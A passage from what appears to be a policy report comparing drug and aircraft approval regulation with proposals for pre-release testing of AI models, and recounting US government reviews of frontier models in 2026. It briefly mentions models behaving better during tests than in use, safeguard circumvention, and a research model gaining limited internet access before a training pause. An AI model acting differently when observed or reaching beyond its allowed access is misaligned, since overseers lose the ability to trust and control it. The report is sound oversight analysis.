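GAO warns that the views of the 14 companies it interviewed don't represent the whole industry. Companies had also complained about growing demands for data in 2015, before the crashes. Thirteen of the 14 also attributed their difficulty exporting to widening differences between national rules, partly because Europe had updated its rules faster than the United States. The FAA had not collected the data needed to measure how much each cause contributed. Still, the companies and the FAA agree that a loss of trust made exporting harder, which suggests that manufacturers benefit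 when other countries trust their regulator.

### Airbus's gains

In 2024 Airbus delivered 766 airliners and Boeing delivered 348. Airbus had pulled ahead under a regulator at least about as strict as Boeing's, so strict certification doesn't prevent a manufacturer from gaining on its main rival.

Airbus benefited from Boeing's crashes, factory problems and 2024 strike, and its A320neo had reached airlines more than a year before the MAX, so European strictness didn't necessarily cause its gains on Boeing. Europe's regulator, EASA, has also held Airbus back by demanding better fire protection for a new fuel tank on the long-range A321XLR, which arrived about a year late.

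The comparison is also weak evidence of what would happen if only one country had strict rules. Boeing and Airbus both need American and European approval, so the rules affect each country's competitive position less than they would if either company could avoid the other's home regulator.

### Small aircraft and the cost of certification

Fixed costs should matter more for small private aircraft, because manufacturers sell fewer of them at much lower prices. If certifying a four-seat aircraft cost $50 million and the company sold 500, that would add $100,000 to the cost of each. Many pilots and manufacturers blamed such costs for the industry's stagnation and for the decades-old engine and instrument designs in many new aircraft.

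American manufacturers shipped about 17,800 aircraft for private and business flying in 1978 but only 928 in 1994. Certification is unlikely to explain most of that collapse, since the main rules for small aircraft dated from the 1960s and the industry had thrived under them. Lawsuits better explain at least part of it. A manufacturer could be sued over an aircraft it had built decades earlier, and Cessna stopped making small piston-engined aircraft in 1986, blaming the cost of liability.

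In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed production, and by 2000 the industry's shipments had roughly tripled. The timing fits the liability explanation, but the economy was also booming, and shipments were still only about a sixth of their 1978 level. Fuel prices, tax changes and a large supply of durable used aircraft had probably also reduced demand. For this industry, relying on lawsuits instead of tests would not have been cheap.

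The FAA has tried to lower the cost of certification. In 2016 it rewrote Part 23, its design rules for small aircraft. The old rules often specified how to build a component, while the new ones specify what the aircraft must be able to do and let companies use industry standards to show that it can. This should make new technology easier to approve. The effect is hard to measure because new aircraft take years to develop, and the pandemic disrupted the industry soon after the rules took effect in 2017.

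The FAA issued a rule in July 2025 that loosens its limits on light-sport aircraft, which need no type certificate because the manufacturer declares that they meet industry standards. The FAA had limited most of them to 1,320 pounds and two seats. The new rule drops the weight limit and allows up to four seats, so larger aircraft can avoid full certification. Its provisions on aircraft design took effect only in July 2026, so it's too early to judge whether they will bring more new models or more accidents.

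### Does certification keep out new rivals?

Boeing and Airbus dominate the market for large airliners, and certification gives them some protection from new competitors. They have experienced staff, powers delegated by regulators, and old designs that they can amend. A newcomer has to build a certification department while also showing that an entirely new aircraft is safe.

Other barriers to entering the airliner market are probably higher than certification. Airbus told GAO that EASA's fees come to about €2 million a year for each aircraft project, a tiny amount compared with the billions of dollars it costs to develop an airliner. The tests cost far more than the fees, though a careful manufacturer would run many of them anyway. A newcomer also needs factories, suppliers and a worldwide repair network.

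Passing certification does not guarantee commercial success, as Canada's Bombardier found. Its C Series won approval in Canada, the United States and Europe by 2016, but development went billions of dollars over budget and Boeing asked the US government to impose tariffs on the aircraft. Airbus took control of the programme in 2018 for no more than a token price and now sells the aircraft as the A220.

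China's state-owned manufacturer COMAC is well funded and has a large home market. China's regulator certified its C919, a competitor to the 737 and A320, in 2022. COMAC still needs approval from the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, to sell the plane to airlines in the EU, and EASA's executive director said in 2025 that this would take another three to six years. Certification therefore shields Boeing and Airbus from COMAC in export markets for now. COMAC is also held back by its dependence on American technology. The C919 uses engines from a joint venture of GE Aerospace and France's Safran, and the United States briefly suspended exports of American technology to COMAC in 2025.

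Foreign certification could also help COMAC catch up. To sell aircraft in China, American companies must give technical information to the Chinese regulator, and some told GAO they feared their trade secrets would reach the Chinese manufacturers it oversees. They also suspected some regulators of asking for data mainly to learn about new technology. One engine manufacturer handed over details it believed were outside the agreed scope of a country's review, because refusing would have delayed the aircraft that needed the engine.

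## How far the drug and aircraft evidence applies to AI

Most of the evidence on what pre-market testing does to an industry comes from drugs, medical devices and aircraft. AI models differ from all three in ways that could raise or lower a developer's costs under the same requirement, and that also affect whether approval regulation would catch dangerous models. If it didn't catch them, it would burden developers without earning the trust that helped stent makers and American aircraft exporters.

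### Where approval regulation fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, set out the conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs and asked whether frontier AI meets them. In their account, approval regulation works by combining testing with a veto. A company runs the tests the regulator wants because it can't sell without permission. It also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because much of its future profit depends on products that still need approval.

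A drug is a particular molecule that stays the same after approval, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of patients. An AI model can change a great deal after release, because its developer or a customer can train it further on new data (fine-tuning) or connect it to software that extends what it can do. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product, and evidence about one version might not apply to the next.

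It's also less clear whom to regulate. The leading developers are well known, but the businesses that build products on their models also affect the risk, since they may add their own safeguards or change how the models behave. These businesses often lack the expertise and inside information to test for that risk.

Carpenter and Ezell see a more serious problem, which is that AI's risks are harder to predict than those of drugs. Drug regulators know where to look for most dangers, such as liver damage, and can estimate from trials how often they occur. For many harms from AI, nobody can calculate a reliable probability, and there may be some that nobody has imagined. In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave, but they mostly look for failures they have already thought of. Financial stress tests had the same weakness before the 2008 crisis, when they didn't include a severe enough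 fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in use.

An AI model can endanger people who don't use it, and its developer may lose control of it. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, but a thief can copy an unreleased model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator would have to approve some kinds of development as well as release. Supervision on that scale would need many more staff. US agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no comparable workforce exists for AI.

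They think the greatest obstacles are enforcement and, perhaps most important, the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. But they don't think approval regulation for AI is impossible. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators could detect it, and a regulator can supervise a handful of wealthy developers more easily than hundreds of small ones.

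Experience with lighter rules could lead to better tests. Drug regulation developed this way, starting with a 1906 law that let the government remove harmful drugs already on sale and leading to the approval system of 1962. But a catastrophe could happen before better tests for AI exist.

### Which way the evidence errs

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, points out that frontier models come out every few months, while the FDA can take years to act. A two-month delay takes up a sixth of the earning life of a model that sells for twelve months, compared with just over 1% for a drug that sells for twelve years. The drug evidence therefore understates the harm to AI developers from each month of delay.

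The drug and aircraft evidence probably overstates how many months testing rules would add for AI developers. Drug trials are slow because companies have to recruit patients and see what happens to them, whereas AI tests mostly run on computers. Carpenter and Ezell note that the experiments, rather than the agency's decision, account for most of the cost of approval regulation. For AI, waiting for the agency could become the larger burden. If the tests took two weeks and the agency had a three-month queue, most of the delay would come from the queue, so developers would depend even more than drug companies do on a well-staffed regulator.

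The drug evidence is too optimistic for AI because developers change their models after release. If every significant update needed a new review, a developer would face the delay several times a year. Aviation's amended certificates are a better guide because they focus on what has changed. A similar rule for AI would save time, but it would favour companies that already had an approved model to amend.

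AI testing is still unsettled, which supports the same conclusion. AI developers would be more like the pioneers in Stern's study of medical devices than like drug companies. Those pioneers waited longer for approval because the FDA hadn't settled what it wanted. A vague test may also give buyers little information, so developers could bear the cost of testing without the increase in sales that stent makers got from informative trials.

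Foreign drug companies had to satisfy the FDA to sell in the United States, which limited how much its rules hurt American companies' competitive position. Congress could also require foreign AI models to meet American rules, but this would be hard to enforce once a developer had published a model's weights for anyone to download. The evidence from drugs and aircraft therefore probably understates the risk that testing or interpretability rules pose to a country's competitive position in AI.

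One partial exception involves rivals that train their own models on a leading model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Those that depend on public access to the leading model can't begin until it goes on sale, so a review would delay them as well.

Certification would probably increase AI sales less than the evidence from other sectors suggests. Doctors used tested stents more because the trials showed what was likely to happen to their own patients, whereas tests for catastrophic AI risks mostly protect people other than the customer. Still, approval might have commercial value if it assured customers that a model would stay available. After the US government restricted access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 and the company shut them down, the libertarian Cato Institute warned that uncertainty about access could disrupt businesses worldwide.

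The drug evidence may overstate how much mandatory testing would hurt small AI firms. In *An FDA for AI?* (Hendrix, 2023), Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, says the cost of data and computing power may already be pushing the industry towards a few large companies. A large training run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A $10 million test would add about 3% to the cost of a $300 million run, so testing would rarely be what kept a new company from building the most advanced models. It would be a bigger obstacle if training became much cheaper or if the rule also covered less capable models.

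### The debate over an FDA for AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped popularise the comparison in 2023 when he told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew on interviews with 20 experts, recommended an approval gate for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Developers would have to prove that their models were safe, whereas when developers voluntarily submit models for government testing, the government has to find any danger.

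The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that approval is valuable for the information it produces. Much of the drug industry was opaque until companies had to research their products to sell them. AI companies still have commercial reasons to disclose little. The institute also wants developers to show that their products work, since regulators can't weigh risks against benefits that nobody has measured. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency.

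Medical devices support this argument only in part. Large trials produced useful evidence about stents, but dropping reviews of many familiar devices had no measurable effect on safety. Approval produces useful evidence when tests can distinguish good products from bad ones. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that tests for catastrophic AI risks can do this yet.

The two institutes disagree about which systems should need approval. AI Now thinks FDA-style testing works best for specific applications, because a regulator can check whether a product does a defined job safely. It calls anticipating every harm from a base model potentially intractable. The Ada Lovelace Institute would put the main approval requirement on foundation models, before their risks spread to thousands of products, and add another for high-risk uses. Requiring approval for foundation models would mostly burden a few rich companies,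 while requiring it for applications would affect many more small firms, although each test could be narrower and cheaper.

Opponents expect either requirement to do more harm than good. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, said AI licensing would lead to "technological stagnation" and threaten American leadership. The Cato Institute expects large companies to capture the regulator and politicians to use it against companies they dislike. It also objects that nobody knows what made the models restricted in 2026 too dangerous to release, or what would have made them safe enough.

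Cato still considers the FDA's process more predictable than those improvised restrictions, because the FDA must base its decisions on specific risks and Congress oversees it. Cato's complaint about vague standards is therefore partly an argument for better rules, but its complaint about delay applies to any approval system.

Supporters accept that approval could favour large firms. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that high compliance costs could reduce the number of developers, and AI Now calls the FDA a clear example of regulation hindering competition. Merlin Stein, who wrote the Ada Lovelace report with Dunlop, replied in Hendrix's interview that one estimate put the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act at less than 2% for the most capable models. He acknowledged that the EU's requirements were lighter than those he proposed.

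Some leading developers now want binding rules. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and a legal power to block dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. In September OpenAI asked Congress to require that models pass evaluations before release, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company also supports outside safety reviews.

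This weakens the argument that large AI companies' opposition to audits in New York and California shows they expect to lose from such rules. But it doesn't prove that they want protection from smaller rivals, since they may prefer one federal rule to several state ones or think the danger justifies the cost.

### The 2026 proposals

Several proposals from 2026 are meant to limit the damage to competition. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* would have CAISI, the federal testing centre, evaluate the most capable models before release. Anthropic's framework (2026) offers several options for stopping dangerous releases. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for the government to set minimum safety standards and check that developers meet them. Third Way's memo calls for a decision on whether each frontier model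 is safe to release.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Who examines the models | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developers of the most capable models, with no threshold specified | CAISI, plus private assessors | None |
| Anthropic | Developers that train models with over 10²⁵ operations and have either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | At least one independent evaluator | Several options, including court orders |
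| ARI | Developers that train models with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year | The government, with private firms possibly joining later | Emergency orders, which courts must review if they are to last |
| Sexton, for Third Way | Any developer releasing a frontier model in the United States | CAISI or licensed private auditors | Yes, but time-limited and reversible where possible |

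Congress is considering stricter rules than OpenAI proposed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in December 2026 that would let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before every release of an advanced model.

### Thresholds that spare small developers

Thomas found that drug regulation reduced research productivity far more at small firms than at large ones, so exempting small developers should protect competition. The size limits in Anthropic's and ARI's proposals would exempt them. OpenAI also says it wants to avoid needless barriers for start-ups, but it doesn't specify a threshold in its blueprint. Khan (2026) warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, that testing could then become a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying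 to reach the frontier.

Even a clear threshold would not fully solve this problem. Under ARI's plan, a company that spends $99 million a year on training is exempt. If a company spends $100 million and has to pay $10 million for tests, the tests cost the equivalent of 10% of its training budget, compared with 0.2% for a rival that spends $5 billion. Some companies might stay below the threshold to avoid the expense. Phasing in the requirements as spending rises would make the jump smaller. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would vary its requirements with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

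Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. As training methods improve, a small company may be able to build a dangerous model without reaching the computing threshold. Anthropic and ARI want regular reviews of the thresholds and suggest moving towards one based on what models can do.

Rules may need to become lighter as well as stricter. Lighter rules for established medical devices brought many more new products, especially from inexperienced firms. ARI's plan would allow simpler technical requirements if safety science improved, but never a lower margin of safety. The regulator also could not remove a category of risk from the law. The whole regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would at least force a review.

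### Published standards and deadlines

Evidence from other industries perhaps best supports clear standards. They sped up device approvals, and Boeing wanted certainty from the FAA more than speed. Under ARI's plan, the government would publish minimum standards and update them on a fixed schedule. If an unexpected danger arose, officials could halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Developers would still face unexpected orders, but they would know how to challenge them.

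There may not yet be much to publish about the least understood risks. Khan notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, although OpenAI's blueprint would require companies to assess both. Definitions can take years to settle. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and four years later officials had still not decided which incidents it covered. A delay like the FDA's six years with drug-coated stents would span many generations of AI models.

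Meeting published standards can also make a product seem safer than it is. The 737 MAX apparently complied with the regulations and still had a deadly flaw. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by publishing its criteria but keeping the exact test questions secret, so that developers couldn't train models to answer them.

OpenAI's blueprint would protect developers from regulatory delays by setting a legal deadline for CAISI's evaluation. If CAISI missed it, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the requirement would then be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead.

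The FDA worked under a similar deadline before 1962, but it could refuse a drug. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could only recommend changes, even if it finished on time and found a serious danger. A deadline with a power to refuse would limit delay while preserving more of the protection.

Charging developers fees could be another approach, since drug user fees helped the FDA work faster without giving companies an automatic right to sell. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year. If five developers each released four models a year and CAISI spent its whole budget testing them, it would have $750,000 per model now and $5 million per model with the larger budget. Fees could cover some of the cost, though AI Now warns that the FDA's dependence on industry fees has given companies influence over the agency.

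### Selling to some customers first

Sexton also proposes tiered release, in which trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get a model before the general public. A developer could earn some revenue and get feedback during the review. Device makers gained a similar benefit by selling stents in Europe while their American trials were running.

Once companies can sell a product, they may lose their reason to finish the tests. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to do further studies. Early access would work better if it expired automatically when a developer failed to supply the remaining evidence.

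### Private assessors

Licensed private firms could add capacity and, supporters hope, keep politicians out of decisions about individual models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have these firms report any imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. But Sexton points out that the bill wouldn't require anyone to decide before release whether a model should go on sale. The firms would also depend on payments from the companies they examined.

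Private assessors don't guarantee speed either, as Europe's slow certification of medical devices shows. Khan adds that few firms are qualified to audit frontier AI, and that the government might be able to do the work sooner and more independently because there are only about five leading developers. A shortage of auditors could soon become a problem, because the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

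The aviation evidence suggests that it matters which tasks the government delegates. Boeing's employees issued certificates for finished aircraft with no apparent loss of quality compared with the FAA, but delegated judgement about the design of the 737 MAX failed badly. ARI similarly says that private firms could eventually check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but that the government should always judge whether the framework is good enough.

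ARI would let private firms begin assessing only after the government certified that there were enough qualified assessors. Developers would pay them through a common fund, and no assessor could depend too heavily on one client. Anthropic suggests rating assessors and randomly assigning the best ones, so that companies can't choose the most lenient, as European device makers can.

### Recognising other countries' tests

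If countries accepted each other's approvals, a developer could pass one set of tests and sell in several markets. Stein told Hendrix that mutual recognition had encouraged countries such as India to raise their standards for medicines. Carpenter and Ezell note that European drug regulation moved towards stricter American standards, despite fears of a race to the bottom. ARI proposes a similar arrangement within the United States, in which a developer that complied with federal rules would also satisfy any state rule that covered the same conduct and was no stricter.

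Common standards have drawbacks too. Khan warns that they would give companies a single set of rules to influence, and Carpenter and Ezell worry that regulators would learn less if they all used the same methods. Recognition also wouldn't protect developers from competition by a rival in a country without comparable tests, except in markets where that rival needed approval to sell.

Recognition of another country's approvals works well only while regulators trust each other, as American aircraft exporters found after the 737 MAX crashes. An American AI regulator that approved a dangerous model could likewise make it harder for every American developer to sell abroad.

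## Government review of AI models in the United States in 2026

In 2026 the US government tested frontier models before release, delayed one company's launch and forced another company's models off the market, although no law required approval. These episodes are the first direct evidence of how government review affects AI developers, but they are few and all involve large companies.

### Testing by agreement

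CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the testers a version with weakened safeguards or none, which shows what the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards.

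NIST didn't say in its announcement how long the evaluations took or whether any of them delayed a release. They didn't necessarily cause delays, because a company can let CAISI test a model while its own staff are still checking it. Testing can also improve the product. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) says that CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic revealed weaknesses in the company's safeguards, which Anthropic then fixed.

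Economic theory suggests that tests increase sales only if buyers learn the results. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A Senate letter that followed the story, *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), praised CAISI's public work comparing Chinese models with American ones and describing security flaws. Such comparisons could help American developers win customers, so the pause may have removed one commercial benefit of testing.

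CAISI has also been unstable. Its director Collin Burns lost the job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, as CyberScoop reported. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The FDA approved drugs faster when it knew the company well, but such familiarity is hard to build with an agency whose leaders keep changing.

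### From a proposed mandate to a voluntary order

The Center for American Progress traces the June executive order to Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In early May, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering mandatory review of models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, publicly suggested something like the FDA's approval process. Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess* reports that this alarmed the industry for nearly a day, until the White House chief of staff reassured it.

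President Trump planned to sign an executive order on government review of AI models on 21 May but called off the signing a few hours beforehand. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump as saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". The draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, and the version he signed on 2 June gave it 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

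For a model that sells for twelve months, the change cut the longest review from a quarter of that time to about a twelfth.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The public could wait longer than 30 days, because the release to partners may come before the general one. The order states that its review provisions don't authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing models.

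### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either version without a licence. The government was concerned that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

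Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers could use it again the next day. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) counts 18 days without the models. Customers who bought access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, because Anthropic restored those services separately.

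The order also affected customers. Anthropic had included Fable 5 in its subscriptions only from 9 to 22 June, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026), so subscribers lost ten of those fourteen days. When the model returned, Anthropic included it for another week with a usage limit. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded its legal powers.

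The product was also slightly worse when it returned, because Anthropic had trained a stricter filter to satisfy the government. The filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model. The company also promised to assign technical staff to work with government testers and to give them significant computing power. A developer of Anthropic's size can provide these resources far more easily than a start-up.

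Anthropic's statements on the shutdown give no figures for lost customers or revenue, and its total revenue is only a rough guide to the effect. The whole shutdown fell in the second quarter. Revenue grew about 144% that quarter over the previous one, and the company made an operating profit, according to the filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). In the third quarter, growth slowed to about 47% and the company had an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

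The 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 didn't stop Anthropic's revenue from growing, but it might have grown faster without the shutdown. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so most of the company's income must still have come from older models, which stayed available. Customers also had less reason to leave, since they could return to the Anthropic model they had used the week before. Weekly usage figures for Anthropic and its rivals would be a much better test than revenue of whether customers left.

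The order was also hard to predict. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had worked with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute before launch to look for weaknesses in the model's safeguards. The Commerce Department's letter gave no details of its concern, so Anthropic didn't know at first what it had to fix. The company said applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt releases of new frontier models.

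The Cato Institute calls the resulting system "a licensing system in disguise" and expects the government to retaliate against companies that refuse the voluntary tests. The Fable 5 case partly supports this. It shows that the government can remove a model from sale without a licensing law, but the government did so even though Anthropic, by its own account, had cooperated with the tests.

Rasser is more concerned about how the government reached its decision. It acted on a report from Amazon, another AI developer, and it's unclear whether anyone independent had checked the claims. He argues that relying on one company's word is a form of regulatory capture. He notes that the Pentagon had been in an open dispute with Anthropic since March, but his argument doesn't depend on the order being retaliation. If the order was retaliation, the episode is weak evidence of how review would affect a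 developer on better terms with the government.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next family of models, GPT-5.6. It was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it began a preview for a small group of partners, 20 according to Quartz (2026). Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access one customer at a time.

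CAISI tested the models during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the models publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. It also used this time for its own testing, some of which it might have done anyway, so the government's request probably added at most 13 days after the preview began.

The delay also affected a less powerful model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes three models, and the middle one, Terra, performs about as well as the earlier GPT-5.5 at half the price. Most customers therefore had to wait two weeks for a large price cut on abilities they could already buy. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them.

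The timing probably limited how much Anthropic and OpenAI gained from each other's trouble. While Anthropic's models were unavailable, OpenAI's newest models were either unannounced or restricted to a few partners. Fable 5 then returned eight days before GPT-5.6 reached the public. Google and other developers had a better opportunity, if they were selling a strong enough model at the time.

The White House denied that it had cleared the launch. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that the timing was entirely up to the companies. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI likewise called its limits voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But the request came less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced a rival to withdraw its models, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing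 could lead to harsher action.

### A framework few companies have seen

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary review. They met the deadline, and a White House official said talks about the next steps were under way, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Officials previewed it in August to a select group of technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

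On 9 September, 28 organisations from the left and right asked the president to publish the White House framework for testing AI models. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), says that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller ones at a disadvantage and could entrench the leading companies' models. Another group, Protect Democracy, had already sued to obtain the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

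A company that hasn't seen the rules has to guess whether its next model will be covered, which makes it harder to submit the model early or tell customers when to expect it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that some developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, didn't know whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would switch to closed models that seemed to have the government's approval.

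The disadvantage is limited while review remains voluntary. A small developer whose models are far from the frontier can release them without review and avoid the delay. Secrecy most harms companies that are close to the threshold, or that sell to banks, hospitals and government agencies that may want reviewed models.

The White House's statement about GPT-5.6 partly answers the coalition, since a company that needs no permission can't be shut out of the market by rules it hasn't seen. But the statement doesn't address the fear that customers will prefer reviewed models. The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, and the coalition accepts that some parts may need to be withheld. However, the government could publish the eligibility rules and deadlines without revealing any questions.

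*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered models and judges which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order also gives no criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to models. The federation suggests publishing such criteria and using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since they don't depend on developers' money. It admits that this would take extra time.

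A restriction on the developer's own staff could be the most burdensome part of the framework. Fortune, citing Axios, reports that models under review would stay in high-security environments for 30 days and that employees would have limited access to them. If researchers lose most of their access for a month, the review would delay work on the next model as well as sales of the current one, although it would also reduce the danger of unreleased models escaping control.

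### OpenAI's pause and the September accord

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October. No regulator ordered this pause, which OpenAI describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI had also announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August.

Unlike a launch delay, a pause in training holds up future models, but OpenAI evidently stayed at the frontier despite its 11-day pause. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, a frontier model that became the first to score 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much earlier the model would have arrived without the pause.

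Unlike Anthropic in June, OpenAI chose what to stop, knew why and could restart once it was satisfied, and its existing products stayed on sale. The permanent changes that followed may matter more than the lost days. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires one review before staff can use a new model and another before its release.

| Episode | What stopped | Dates in 2026 | Who decided when it ended |
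|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | All access to a model already on sale | 12 June to 1 July | The government |
| GPT-5.6 | Public release; a few partners had access | 26 June to 9 July | OpenAI, officially, after government testing |
| OpenAI's pause | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI |

On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) that the president also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

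In early December, six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) names them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and describes the accord as nonbinding. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The accord does not cover smaller developers, but the practices the six companies adopt could easily become the standard that later laws apply to everyone.

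### Testing, surprise and secrecy

Testing itself seems to have placed only a small burden on the leading developers, which agreed to it voluntarily. The one launch publicly known to have waited for CAISI's tests was delayed by 13 days, which included negotiations over which customers could have access. Testing slows these companies' releases a little and probably has little effect on their domestic position, as long as their main rivals also take part.

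Unpredictable intervention looks more harmful. The Fable 5 order lasted only five days longer than the GPT-5.6 delay, but it took away a product that customers were already using. A business that has built its software around a model may respond by keeping a second supplier ready, which costs it money and makes the first supplier easier to leave. Foreign customers have the most reason to do this because the order targeted them. Even a brief shutdown could therefore weaken American developers' competitive position if buyers come to see American models as unreliable. So far, the only support for expecting such a shift is this reasoning and critics' warnings.

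Unequal access to the rules affects companies' competitive position within the United States without delaying the favoured companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports the coalition's view that all other companies have to work without knowing the rules. This harm is easier to remove than the others because the government could easily publish the eligibility rules, whereas testing always takes some time and no government will give up its emergency powers entirely.

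### Why a lasting mandate could work differently

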